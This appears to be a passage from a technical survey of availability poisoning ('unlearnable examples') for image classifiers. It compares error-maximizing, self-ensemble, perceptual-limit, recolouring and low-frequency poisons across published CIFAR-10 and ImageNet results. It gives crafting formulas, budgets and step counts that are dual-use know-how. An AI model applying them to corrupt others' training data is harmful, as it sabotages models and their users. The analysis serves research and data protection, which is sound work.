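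Two experiments would distinguish between these explanations. Shrinking the ImageNet photographs to 32 pixels before poisoning them would remove the advantage of size, and shuffling the list of targets would remove the advantage of related classes. If the drop from halving the budget stayed near 3% in both cases, excess strength would be the most likely reason.

### What more steps can buy

The budget limits how far each value may move, but the poisoner must also choose which values to raise and which to lower. With a step size of 1/255, a value can reach the limit of 8/255 in eight steps. The remaining steps of a 250-step attack revise the perturbation's pattern within that limit. This is useful because the gradient changes as the image does, so a value that was raised at first may later work better if lowered.

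Fowl and colleagues tested poisons made with 50, 100 and 250 steps at 8/255. Each increase in steps strengthened the poison against all five victims, not just the ResNet-18. The victims' accuracies ranged from 15.29% to 25.10% with 50 steps and from 6.11% to 10.98% with 250.

Cutting the steps from 250 to 50 reduces the untargeted poison's damage to the ResNet-18 by about 12%, whereas halving the budget reduces it by 38%. Within this range, a shortage of computing time weakens the poison less than a shortage of budget. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' 10-step poison still reduced final accuracy to 61.84%, so the effect of adding steps is more gradual than Liu and colleagues suggest. Drawing on earlier work, they state that ordinary 20-step adversarial examples fail to mislead a network during training, while 250-step ones succeed.

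Other crafting choices matter more than the number of steps. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one gradient step, leaves the ResNet-18 with 76.35% accuracy at 8/255. This poison is much weaker than the one the 250-step attack produces with half the budget. An attack that keeps the repeated steps but uses the Carlini–Wagner loss, a common alternative objective for adversarial attacks, leaves accuracy at 48.40%. At a fixed budget of 8/255, the choice of method can therefore determine whether a poison barely works or drives accuracy below chance.

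The crafting model matters as well. Poisons crafted on a VGG19 leave a ResNet-18 victim with 18.53% accuracy, three times the figure for poisons crafted on a ResNet-18. Poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 also do more damage to a VGG19 victim, leaving it with 10.98% accuracy, compared with 20.88% for poisons crafted on another VGG19, so matching architectures doesn't explain the difference. A perturbation computed against one frozen network depends on what that network responds to, and some networks produce stronger poisons than others. Attacking several networks at once is an obvious remedy, but training them takes a lot of compute.

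### Self-Ensemble Protection

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Ensemble Protection* (SEP), obtained several networks with less computation by training one crafting model and saving copies of it during training. These copies, called checkpoints, have the same architecture but different weights. SEP looks for a perturbation that fools all of them.

Their argument starts from the fact that the victim network passes through many states during training. Images that an ordinarily trained network misclassifies at every stage are outside what ordinary training can handle, so a network that learns from them should in turn misclassify normal images. This reasoning motivates the method without proving that it works, but the experiments at small budgets support it.

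The procedure for CIFAR-10 begins with a ResNet-18 trained on clean images for 120 epochs. The poisoner saves a checkpoint every eight epochs, which gives 15 in all. For the basic version of the attack, they add up the gradients from the $n$ checkpoints:

$$G(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta_k),\,g(y))$$

Here $\theta_k$ denotes the weights at checkpoint $k$, and $g(y)$ is the wrong class chosen for label $y$. This class is five places along the list from $y$, whereas Fowl and colleagues used three. The poisoner then takes the same PGD steps as in the ordinary class-targeted attack, with $G$ as the gradient.

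Adding gradients from several checkpoints helps only if the gradients differ, since 15 identical gradients would be no better than one. Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of different checkpoints on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images were nearly perpendicular, much like those of five different architectures. Random directions in 3,072 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this result shows that the checkpoints differ, but evidence that the differences are useful has to come from the accuracy results.

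The next ingredient, feature alignment, changes what the attack aims for. Just before its final layer, a classifier reduces an image to a list of numbers, its features. Late in training, the features of all images in a class gather tightly around their average, a pattern known as neural collapse. Chen and colleagues therefore pull each image's features toward the average of the wrong class, at every checkpoint:

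$$G_{\text{FA}}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x\,\big\lVert h_k(x)-\bar{h}_k(g(y))\big\rVert^2$$

The function $h_k$ gives the features at checkpoint $k$, and $\bar{h}_k(g(y))$ is their average over the clean images of the target class. The ordinary loss only pushes the image toward being classified under the wrong label, whereas feature alignment pushes all its features toward those of a typical member of the wrong class. This gives the attack a more detailed goal without requiring more resources.

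The last ingredient, variance reduction, looks ahead before each real step. The poisoner computes the gradient $g_k$ at the current image for every checkpoint, along with their average $\bar{g}$. They then make a trial copy $\hat{x}$ of the image and repeat the following update 15 times, each time picking one checkpoint $k$ at random:

$$u\leftarrow u+\nabla_x\lVert h_k(\hat{x})-\bar{h}_k(g(y))\rVert^2-(g_k-\bar{g})$$

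The total $u$ starts at zero. The middle term is the chosen checkpoint's gradient at the trial copy, and the bracket removes the difference between that checkpoint's gradient and the average gradient at the start. After each update to $u$, the trial copy moves one step in the direction of $u$. After 15 rounds, the poisoner discards the trial copy and applies the accumulated direction to the real image. This keeps any single checkpoint from moving the image toward a perturbation that works only for that checkpoint. The full attack updates the real image 30 times.

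### Results at 2/255

Chen and colleagues compared the parts of their method, SEP, with their own run of Fowl and colleagues' poison at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. Fowl and colleagues' method trains its crafting model for 40 epochs and computes 1,000 gradients per image, while SEP trains for 120 epochs and computes 900. Counting each epoch as one more pass over an image, the totals are closely matched at 1,040 and 1,020. They also tested an ordinary ensemble of 30 separately trained networks, with six random starts for each of five architectures.

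| Poison at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 | Training epochs | ResNet-18 accuracy (%) | Mean over five victims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original error-maximizing poison | 40 | 41.35 | 45.1 |
| 30 checkpoints | 120 | 19.92 | 21.3 |
| 30 checkpoints, feature alignment | 120 | 16.91 | 19.8 |
| 15 checkpoints, feature alignment, variance reduction | 120 | 14.68 | 17.5 |
| 30 separate networks | 3,600 | 16.32 | 19.9 |

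Nearly all the gain comes from the checkpoints, which lower the mean accuracy by 24 points. Feature alignment and variance reduction together lower it by about four more. The separate networks do only slightly better than the checkpoints alone, although they need 30 times as much training. Chen and colleagues varied the number of checkpoints from 3 to 120 and found little improvement beyond 30.

The comparison may somewhat disadvantage the older method. Chen and colleagues cut its restarts, the repeated attempts from different starting perturbations, from eight to four to match computation. They list a step size of 1/255 for it, and if they kept that step size for the 2/255 budget, each step covered half the budget and left little room for fine adjustment. The models used to craft the poisons also trained for different lengths of time. A gap of 27 points is too large for these differences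 to explain easily, but a control that attacked only the final 120-epoch network would show how much the checkpoints themselves contribute.

At 8/255 the advantage nearly disappears. SEP leaves the ResNet-18 with 4.73% accuracy, against 6.25% for the original poison. Better optimization therefore helps most when the budget is small. SEP at 2/255 is stronger than the original class-targeted poison at 4/255, which left 23.79% accuracy, and slightly stronger than the 50-step untargeted poison at 8/255, which left 16.53%. These last two comparisons use results from different laboratories, so the second, a gap of less than two points, is best treated as a tie.

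Results on other datasets show where a budget of 2/255 is enough. The last column below uses Chen and colleagues' approximate clean accuracies of 95% for CIFAR-10, 75% for CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and 78% for part of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Victim | SEP at 8/255 (%) | SEP at 2/255 (%) | Damage kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 4.73 | 14.68 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 5.61 | 23.66 | 80 |
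| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 3.76 | 15.02 | 88 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 2.65 | 21.16 | 74 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 3.15 | 66.73 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 2.43 | 21.85 | 73 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | ResNet-18 | 0.00 | 8.80 | 89 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | VGG16 | 0.60 | 27.00 | 66 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | DenseNet-121 | 0.20 | 9.40 | 88 |

The poison may have had no effect on the VGG16 trained on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of only 64.57% on that dataset for VGG19, a close relative, although they trained it differently. The same poisoned images left the other four victims with between 19% and 28% accuracy. Chen and colleagues do not explain the VGG16 result, but VGG networks were also the most resistant victims in both laboratories' CIFAR-10 tests below 8/255. This exception matters more to a protector than the average does, because a scraper can train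 several architectures, test them on a few clean images and keep whichever works.

The ImageNet figures come from an easier task than poisoning the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues trained on 100 classes, poisoned ten visibly different animal classes and left the other 90 clean. They measured accuracy only on the poisoned ten. In a related test on CIFAR-10, they poisoned five classes with features of the other five, and the network classified all clean images of the poisoned classes as unpoisoned classes. When a victim can no longer recognize images from the poisoned classes, it can thus assign them to clean ones. The original method kept 97% of its damage at 4/255 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes poisoned, but these results don't show how SEP would do in that setting at 2/255.

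Chen and colleagues describe the 2/255 perturbations as invisible even under close inspection. Their evidence is a set of printed examples, but they deliberately picked photographs with plain backgrounds, where noise is easiest to see. SSIM also improves sharply on such backgrounds as the budget shrinks. Full-budget speckle on an even patch scores 0.48 at 8/255, 0.79 at 4/255 and 0.94 at 2/255. A smaller budget doesn't guarantee an equal gain against a detector, because a detector can combine faint evidence from the whole dataset.

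### Newer tests at the old budget

Two more recent comparisons include error-maximizing poisons, both at 8/255. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on the class-targeted poison and obtained 29.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 33.75% on CIFAR-100 and 1.20% on 100 classes of ImageNet. Liu and colleagues obtained 19.11% on CIFAR-10. Both CIFAR-10 results are well above the 7.25% that Fowl and colleagues report for the same kind of poison, dataset, budget and victim architecture. The gap is larger on CIFAR-100, where Chen and colleagues list 3.49% and Ye and colleagues 33.75%.

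Results on CIFAR-10 differ between laboratories by as much as 23 points, more than the 17 points by which halving the budget weakens the class-targeted poison in Fowl and colleagues' own test. None of the papers isolates the cause, but one possibility is the victim's training routine. When Liu and colleagues turned off the usual random flips and crops, accuracy under the class-targeted poison rose from 19.11% to 35.90%, although this also lowered accuracy on clean data. Comparing two budgets is therefore meaningful only when one laboratory has measured both under the same conditions.

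The newer tests support the ranking of the two methods. Liu and colleagues found that SEP left the ResNet-18 with 8.94% accuracy, ten points lower than the class-targeted poison did, and was stronger in seven of their nine data-augmentation settings. SEP took 7.4 hours to craft, against 11.2 for the class-targeted poison. SEP's advantage in their test is much larger than the 1.5 points in Chen and colleagues' comparison at 8/255, but it does not independently confirm the 14.68% result at 2/255.

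This comparison of budgets uses only final accuracies. Chen and colleagues plot test accuracy throughout training for the 2/255 poisons but don't tabulate the peaks, and Fowl and colleagues give no peaks for 4/255. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy drops suddenly near the start of training and that the methods' results differ clearly only after epoch 75, when the learning rate falls. A fainter perturbation may take the victim longer to learn, and the victim's test accuracy tends to peak higher when it learns a poison slowly. If so, lowering the budget would weaken the poison more against a victim who keeps the best checkpoint than the final accuracies suggest. Recording the peaks at 8/255, 4/255 and 2/255 in a single set of runs would show whether this happens.

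## Can a perceptual limit replace the norm budget?

A norm budget allows the same change to a pixel in a clear sky as to one in gravel, although noise is easier to see in the sky. A poisoner could instead limit a perceptual measure such as SSIM or LPIPS during crafting, and change individual pixels more where people are unlikely to notice. Researchers have used such limits with some success to attack networks that are already trained. But no published study appears to report how the strength of an error-maximizing poison changes as an LPIPS or SSIM limit tightens. The closest evidence, from poisons that recolour or warp the training images, is mixed.

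### Penalties and hard caps

One way to build in a perceptual limit is to subtract a penalty for visible change from the attack's objective. With $d$ as the LPIPS distance and the crafting model's weights frozen at $\theta^*$, an untargeted poison then solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta^*),y)-\lambda\,d(x,x+\delta)$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much extra loss justifies a given amount of visible change. It doesn't guarantee a maximum, so an image on which the attack gains a lot can end up much more visibly altered than the rest. The alternative is a hard cap $\tau$ that applies to every image:

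$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta^*),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x+\delta)\le\tau$$

A cap on LPIPS is harder to enforce than a norm budget. The poisoner can bring an image back within its norm budget by clipping each colour value separately. LPIPS uses a neural network that processes all the values together, so no equally simple rule exists for it.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, developed two attacks that respect an LPIPS cap. Both are test-time attacks, meaning that they alter an image to fool a finished network. The first, Perceptual PGD, follows the same pattern as ordinary PGD, with the LPIPS cap in place of the norm budget. The best small step is

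$$\delta^*=\eta\,\frac{(J^{\top}J)^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}}{\lVert (J^{+})^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert_2}$$

Here $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the attack's loss, $J$ holds the derivatives of the LPIPS network's features with respect to the colour values, and $J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$. The denominator only scales the step so that its LPIPS length is $\eta$. The factor $(J^{\top}J)^{-1}$ enlarges the step in directions that barely affect LPIPS. This is useful if people are also insensitive to those changes, but otherwise it steers the attack towards visible changes that LPIPS hardly measures. Kettunen and colleagues found that images within a small LPIPS distance of a photograph can look wildly different from it.

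Computing the exact step takes too much computation, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate it with five rounds of an iterative solver. They return to the cap using a version of Newton's method, which usually needs two or three steps. They also tried bisection, a line search that repeatedly halves an interval to find where the distance meets the cap.

Their second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, combines a penalty with a cap:

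$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta^*),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,d(x,x+\delta)-\tau\big)$$

The penalty is zero until the image exceeds the cap. The attack runs the optimization five times, starting with $\lambda=0.01$ and multiplying it by ten whenever the result lies outside the cap. If the final image is outside the cap, the attack projects it back within the cap.

Either method would make poisoning slower. When a separate network computes LPIPS, Perceptual PGD needs more than ten forward and ten backward passes for each step, whereas ordinary PGD needs one of each. The Lagrangian attack needs about 15 forward and 10 backward passes for each step of one optimization. This slowdown matters more to a poisoner, who has to alter tens of thousands of images, often with hundreds of steps each, than to a test-time attacker, who may have only a few to alter.

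### What a perceptual limit permits

*Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss* (Quan, Guo and Srivastava, 2021) shows two noisy copies of one photograph, both with a PSNR of 19.46 dB, which is a root-mean-square change of about 27 levels out of 255. A budget of 8/255 would forbid both copies. One looks grainy because its noise is spread evenly. In the other, the noise follows the picture's existing detail and is much harder to see.

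Quan and colleagues put this into crafting by giving each pixel a weight $M_j$ that depends on whether it belongs to a smooth area, an edge or a texture. Their attack then minimizes

$$\sum_j M_j^2\,\delta_j^2$$

while keeping the image in the wrong class. They tested it on attackers who see only a network's predicted class and can ask for a limited number of predictions. With one such attack and 12,000 predictions, the weighted distance produced images with an SSIM of 0.80, against 0.55 for the ordinary ℓ2 distance. Yet the typical change was larger, at 14.2 levels instead of 11.4. Part of this gain is built in, because SSIM also forgives noise on textured patches.

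Perceptual limits also permit changes that have little to do with texture. A uniform shift in brightness barely changes SSIM, and LPIPS may stay low when a picture moves slightly sideways. An attacker can also use a functional attack, which applies one function to every pixel, for example to make every pixel of a certain green slightly yellower. The norm budget forbids this if a colour moves by more than 8 levels, even if the result looks like an ordinary photograph taken in warmer light.

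### How much test-time attacks gain

Laidlaw and colleagues tested visibility with recruited viewers, which the comparisons of poisons did not do. Participants saw an original photograph and an altered copy for one second each, in random order with a short blank between them, and then said whether the two were the same. The study collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. Participants called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time.

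The average LPIPS distance of an attack correlated strongly with the share of its images that people called different (r = 0.94). This supports using LPIPS to set limits for whole classes of attack, but an average over many images doesn't show that LPIPS is reliable for each one. Laidlaw and colleagues also computed the altered images against adversarially trained networks, whereas an effective poison is computed against an ordinary network and may look different.

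The study made it possible to compare attacks at roughly equal visibility. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the most resistant classifier in the study kept 45.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack but only 2.4% under the Lagrangian attack. But the ℓ∞ attack already reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero. A poisoner crafts images against an ordinary classifier, so a perceptual limit could hardly raise the rate at which they fool it. To be worth using, the limit would have to make the poison less visible or more harmful in training.

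A poisoner also cannot copy the cap directly from Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, because they leave out the fitted LPIPS weights and take the square root of the summed differences. A cap of 0.5 on their scale is 0.25 before the square root, and applying the weights would change the value again.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, measured the trade-off between quality and success more directly, using SSIM. They add $\lambda_k(\mathrm{SSIM}-T)$ to the attack's objective, where $T$ is the desired quality, and adjust the weight for each image after every step:

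$$\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k-r\,(\mathrm{SSIM}-T)$$

The constant $r$ sets how fast the weight $\lambda$ changes. $\lambda$ rises when image quality is below the target, so quality counts for more, and falls when quality is above the target, so the attack becomes more aggressive. The method therefore adapts to each image. Some images lie close to a decision boundary and need little change to cross it.

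They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested the altered images on three networks that were not used to craft them. The table gives the mean success over those networks for two standard attacks. MI-FGSM adds momentum to the gradient steps, and DIM randomly transforms the image before computing each gradient.

| Attack | Limit | Success (%) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ε = 4/255 | 58.8 | 0.958 | 0.151 |
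| MI-FGSM | ε = 8/255 | 80.6 | 0.872 | 0.255 |
| MI-FGSM | SSIM target 0.96 | 87.6 | 0.958 | 0.276 |
| MI-FGSM | SSIM target 0.98 | 81.9 | 0.974 | 0.228 |
| DIM | ε = 4/255 | 62.0 | 0.927 | 0.139 |
| DIM | ε = 8/255 | 86.6 | 0.794 | 0.265 |
| DIM | SSIM target 0.98 | 85.5 | 0.972 | 0.134 |

At an SSIM of 0.958, the penalty raises MI-FGSM's success from 58.8% to 87.6%, but LPIPS distance, which the attack did not optimize, nearly doubles. At similar LPIPS distances, the penalty helps very little, with 81.9% success at 0.228 compared with 80.6% at 0.255 without it. Most of the apparent improvement for MI-FGSM therefore comes from scoring the images with the measure the attack optimized. For DIM, the penalty raises success from 62.0% to 85.5% at an LPIPS distance of about 0.135, and SSIM rises too.

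Success still falls as the quality target rises. For MI-FGSM, it drops from 92.1% at a target of 0.92 to 74.6% at 0.999. The average SSIM at the 0.999 target was only 0.984, so the penalty does not guarantee that images meet the target. Yang and colleagues also replaced the usual sign steps with Adam, a common optimizer, which worked much better with their penalty than momentum did. The gains in the table therefore reflect both the penalty and the change of optimizer.

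The choice between SSIM and LPIPS may matter less for other attacks. *DASH* (2025) describes another test-time attack with an SSIM constraint and reports similar results with LPIPS.

### Recolouring and warping as poisons

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues made poisons out of changes like these. They first used ReColorAdv, a functional attack that learns to map each colour in an image to a new one. They then added StAdv, which warps the image by shifting pixels slightly, and finally an ordinary additive perturbation. The table compares the results with their PGD poisons on CIFAR-10. The second column gives the share of poisoned images that newly trained networks misclassify, averaged over four architectures. The last two columns give the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the poison.

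| Poison | Fools other networks (%) | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring | 59.64 | 87.09 | 86.93 |
| Recolouring and warping | 84.52 | 83.82 | 83.37 |
| Recolouring, warping and additive | 91.13 | 80.31 | 80.00 |
| 10-step PGD | 17.34 | 83.43 | 61.84 |
| 100-step PGD | 80.26 | 45.02 | 11.59 |
| 250-step PGD | 91.70 | 57.30 | 8.15 |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 12.14 | 66.58 | 11.64 |

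Training on clean data gives about 94% accuracy, so recolouring lowers the victim's accuracy by only about seven points, and all three changes together lower it by about 14. Yet the combined attack fools other networks as often as the 250-step PGD poison, which leaves the victim with a tenth of the accuracy. By contrast, random noise fools hardly any network but lowers final accuracy more than most poisons do.

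The experiment has several confounds:

- The functional attacks have limits of their own instead of the 8/255 budget, and the paper gives no PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS scores that would show whether they are more or less visible than the PGD poisons.
- Sandoval-Segura and colleagues targeted their PGD poisons at chosen wrong classes but do not say whether they did so for the functional ones. If the functional attacks were untargeted, the images of a class could have moved toward different wrong classes.
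- They crafted the 100-step PGD poison on a ResNet-50 and the functional poisons on a ResNet-18. This is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 250-step poison also came from a ResNet-18, though it had more steps.
- All the poison accuracies come from one victim architecture trained on one dataset in one study.

These poisons also had no LPIPS or SSIM cap. They are examples of changes that a perceptual limit would allow, so we can't tell from them how effective the best poison under such a limit would be.

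### Why fooling a network is not enough

A test-time attack only has to make one frozen network misclassify the altered image, whereas a poisoned image has to affect a network that can still adjust its weights. One way to fix a network that misclassifies recoloured dogs is to train it on recoloured dogs labelled "dog", and a poisoner who recolours training images supplies exactly that data. The victim network can learn to tolerate unusual colours, much as it does when its training routine varies colours at random, and still recognize dogs by shape.

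Laidlaw and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained networks to resist recolouring attacks by using recoloured adversarial examples as training data. This reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 94.8% to 93.4%, and raised it by a point on their ImageNet classes, to 90.1%. The comparison is limited, however, because adversarial training computes new perturbations as the network changes, while a poison stays fixed. Training on fresh ℓ∞ perturbations left 86.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas fixed ℓ∞ perturbations make the strongest error-maximizing poisons.

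To do serious damage, a fixed change must give the victim model a feature that predicts the label across thousands of images, is easier to learn than the real content, and is missing or misleading on clean images. An additive perturbation can draw faint cat features on every dog because the poisoner chooses each of its 3,072 values. A recolouring can't draw anything because it must change all pixels of the same colour in the same way. If each dog also gets a different recolouring, chosen to fool the crafting model, the colours may not predict the label at all.

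The training curves support this. With each functional poison, the victim's peak and final accuracy differ by less than half a point, so the victim learns the real content and keeps using it. With the 250-step poison, accuracy peaks early, then collapses as the victim comes to rely on the perturbation.

Adding a PGD-style perturbation to the recolouring and warping does not restore the damage, and the reason is less obvious. The recolouring and warping may already push the image into a wrong class, so that the additive perturbation contributes less. An objective that stops rewarding the attack once the image is misclassified would then produce only weak wrong-class features. A poison made from the additive perturbation alone, with the same loss, limits and crafting network, would help test this.

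An actual LPIPS cap could also make the poison less effective, because it limits changes in a classifier's features and the poison relies on such changes. If the LPIPS network and the crafting model respond to similar patterns, the cap restricts the very changes the poison needs. A test-time attack suffers less because it only has to move an input across a decision boundary. Replacing the norm budget with an LPIPS cap might therefore weaken a poison more than results on already trained networks suggest.

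### One colour shift for each class

Poisoning papers have mostly kept the norm budget, and Li and colleagues still used 8/255 in 2026 to keep their perturbations imperceptible. Some methods are designed for stealth but have no perceptual cap. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of Meng and colleagues, who hide pictures inside photographs.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, come closest to an error-maximizing poison with a perceptual limit. Their method, DUNE, adds two perturbations to each image. The first is an ordinary class-targeted one, made with 30 PGD steps within 8/255. The second adds a fixed amount to the red, green and blue values of every pixel, with the same three amounts for all images of a class. A gradient-free search chooses these amounts so that the crafting model tends to place the images in the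 wrong class. The objective of the colour search includes the penalty

$$\max(0,\,20-\mathrm{PSNR})+\max(0,\,0.80-\mathrm{SSIM})+\max(0,\,\mathrm{LPIPS}-0.03)$$

The PSNR, LPIPS and SSIM terms differ greatly in strength. Falling 1 dB below the PSNR threshold adds 1 to the objective. Exceeding the LPIPS threshold by 0.1, more than three times the permitted distance, adds only 0.1, which a small improvement in the attack's loss can outweigh. The SSIM term is equally weak, and a uniform shift rarely triggers it. For example, brightening a uniform mid-grey patch by 25 levels still gives an SSIM of 0.98. PSNR is therefore probably the only effective limit, and its 20 dB threshold allows a typical change of 25.5 levels, about three times the usual norm budget.

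Within these limits, the colour shift alone left a ResNet-18 with 32.41% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 31.41% that Fowl and colleagues' poison left in the same laboratory. When Wang and colleagues chose the shift using five checkpoints of the crafting model instead of one, accuracy fell to 20.70%.

Colour changes can thus make a strong poison, although the recolouring attack barely harmed the victim. DUNE probably works better because it gives every dog the same tint, so the tint predicts the label. Differences in strength could also contribute, but neither paper measures the two colour changes on a common scale. The colour shift may not even need to resemble a wrong class, since one random pattern per class also works well.

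However, the colour shift adds almost nothing to a good additive poison when the victim trains normally. The additive part alone, crafted with the five checkpoints, reduced the victim's accuracy to 12.77%, and the full method reduced it to 12.54%. Wang and colleagues included the shift mainly to resist countermeasures. They varied four other settings of their method but not the three perceptual thresholds, so their results don't show how much a stricter limit would weaken the poison.

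An experiment could compare the two limits directly by crafting one class-targeted poison under several LPIPS caps and several norm budgets, with the same crafting model and victim. Viewers would then judge how visible the changes are in both sets of images, to show which limit allows more damage at equal visibility.

### LPIPS limits for faces and image generators

The best-known protection tools with LPIPS limits have other goals. LowKey, which Cherepanova and colleagues published in 2021, alters face photographs so that recognition systems can't match them to other pictures of the same person. It subtracts a weighted LPIPS distance from its attack objective as a penalty, but sets no fixed cap on that distance. In the paper's reported tests, it reduced the accuracy of commercial recognition services from Amazon and Microsoft to below 1%. Those services had already finished training, so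 LowKey is a test-time attack. Its success, like the 91% rate at which the functional poisons fool other networks, is therefore little evidence about poisoning.

Glaze, by Shan and colleagues (2023), protects artists from image generators trained to copy their style. It moves an artwork's features toward those of a different style and applies an LPIPS penalty only above a chosen threshold, much like the Lagrangian attack. In its evaluation, artists judged the protection successful in more than 92% of cases under normal conditions. Nightshade, a later system from the same group, also limits LPIPS, but it is meant to sabotage a generator by making it associate a word with the wrong thing, so that a request for a dog might produce a cat. The group reported that fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt a single prompt.

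Glaze and Nightshade show that a perturbation can stay within an LPIPS limit and still affect training. But neither has to lower a classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs. Glaze only has to spoil the imitation of one style. Nightshade attacks one concept at a time, and a generator may have seen relatively few examples of that concept. An error-maximizing poison, by contrast, must keep the victim model from learning any class.

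## Do smooth or low-frequency poisons work?

A poisoner can also keep the usual norm budget but make only broad, gradual changes. In the main experiment with such poisons, random smooth patterns lowered a victim's final accuracy from about 94% to between 29% and 49%. Random pixel noise with the same budget lowered it to 12%, but most of the smooth patterns did more damage to a victim who kept the model from the best epoch. None of these patterns were made by attacking a network, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about error-maximizing poisons.

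### Keeping one corner of the DCT

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) writes an image as a sum of cosine patterns, from a single even shade to a fine checkerboard. Let $\delta$ be one colour channel of a perturbation, $d$ pixels high and wide. Its DCT coefficients form the matrix

$$V=C\,\delta\,C^{\top},\qquad C_{jk}=N_j\cos\frac{\pi j(2k+1)}{2d}$$

where $j$ and $k$ run from 0 to $d-1$, $N_0=\sqrt{1/d}$ and $N_j=\sqrt{2/d}$ for every other $j$. Each coefficient $V_{j_1j_2}$ gives the amount of one pattern in the perturbation. The pattern for $(j_1,j_2)$ completes $j_1/2$ cycles in one direction and $j_2/2$ in the other, so small indices mean low frequencies. The transform keeps the ℓ2 norm unchanged and has an exact inverse.

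To confine a perturbation to low frequencies, the poisoner keeps the $n\times n$ corner of coefficients with the smallest indices, sets the rest to zero and inverts the transform. We call this operation $P_n$. On a CIFAR-10 image, $n=8$ keeps 64 of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel, so the poisoner can choose 192 numbers instead of 3,072.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, built this restriction into an iterative test-time attack by computing the loss on $x+P_n(\delta)$. A class-targeted poison could use it as a projection inside PGD:

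$$\tilde\delta=P_n\Big(\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta^*),g(y))\big)\Big),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\tilde\delta\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\tilde\delta\rVert_\infty}\Big)$$

The sign function acts on each value separately and brings back high frequencies, so the projection onto low frequencies has to come after it. Clipping would also bring them back, so the formula scales down the whole perturbation to fit the budget instead. Smooth patterns also use less of the budget. A cosine wave that varies both horizontally and vertically and peaks at 8 levels has a root-mean-square change of 4 levels, whereas speckle can change every value by 8.

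### Why test-time attackers chose low frequencies

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) wanted to help attackers who cannot see inside a network and must search by requesting one prediction after another. This search is difficult because most random changes to a photograph's 150,528 colour values achieve nothing. They reasoned that networks should respond most strongly to low frequencies, which hold most of the recognizable content of photographs, as JPEG compression shows.

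Tests with random noise supported this idea. At the same root-mean-square change, low-frequency noise altered a ResNet-50's predictions more often than pixel noise. It worked best when limited to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, or 1/64 of the coefficients. Restricting two existing attacks to low frequencies cut the number of predictions they needed by a factor of two to four. It also helped them get past defences such as JPEG compression, which mainly removes fine detail.

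An error-maximizing poisoner doesn't need to limit how many predictions they request, because they have the crafting model and can compute its gradients. Restricting the poison to low frequencies then only makes the attack harder. Guo and colleagues showed this on ImageNet with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools a network. When limited to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, the attack still fooled the network every time, but the typical change rose from 1.3 levels to 2.1. With a sixteenth, success fell to 95.5% and the typical change was 3.2 levels. With a thirty-second, success fell to 56%.

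Sharma and colleagues found that restricting perturbations to low frequencies helped attacks on ImageNet only against defended networks, such as those with adversarial training. Restricting them to the same number of middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies worked less well, so the benefit came from the low frequencies and not from a smaller search space. Against undefended networks, the restriction brought no improvement. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack's success rate even against an adversarially trained network, from 54.6% with all frequencies to 37.0% with only the lowest 8 × 8 and 26.5% with only the lowest 4 × 4. Effective error-maximizing poisons are crafted on undefended models, so these results give little reason to expect low-frequency versions to be stronger.

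### Random low-frequency poisons

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried low frequencies for a different reason. Convolutional networks seem to be biased toward coarse patterns, so a victim network might learn such a pattern before it learns the real content. For each CIFAR-10 class, they filled an $n\times n$ corner of DCT coefficients with random Gaussian numbers, set the rest to zero and inverted the transform. They added the resulting pattern to every image of the class and trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs.

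| Random pattern for each class | Peak accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 coefficients | 53.51 | 45.36 |
| 3 × 3 | 43.36 | 42.71 |
| 4 × 4 | 48.59 | 48.59 |
| 5 × 5 | 47.16 | 29.12 |
| 6 × 6 | 51.04 | 39.40 |
| 7 × 7 | 53.72 | 32.74 |
| 8 × 8 | 75.96 | 41.54 |
| Pixel noise, no frequency limit | 66.58 | 11.64 |

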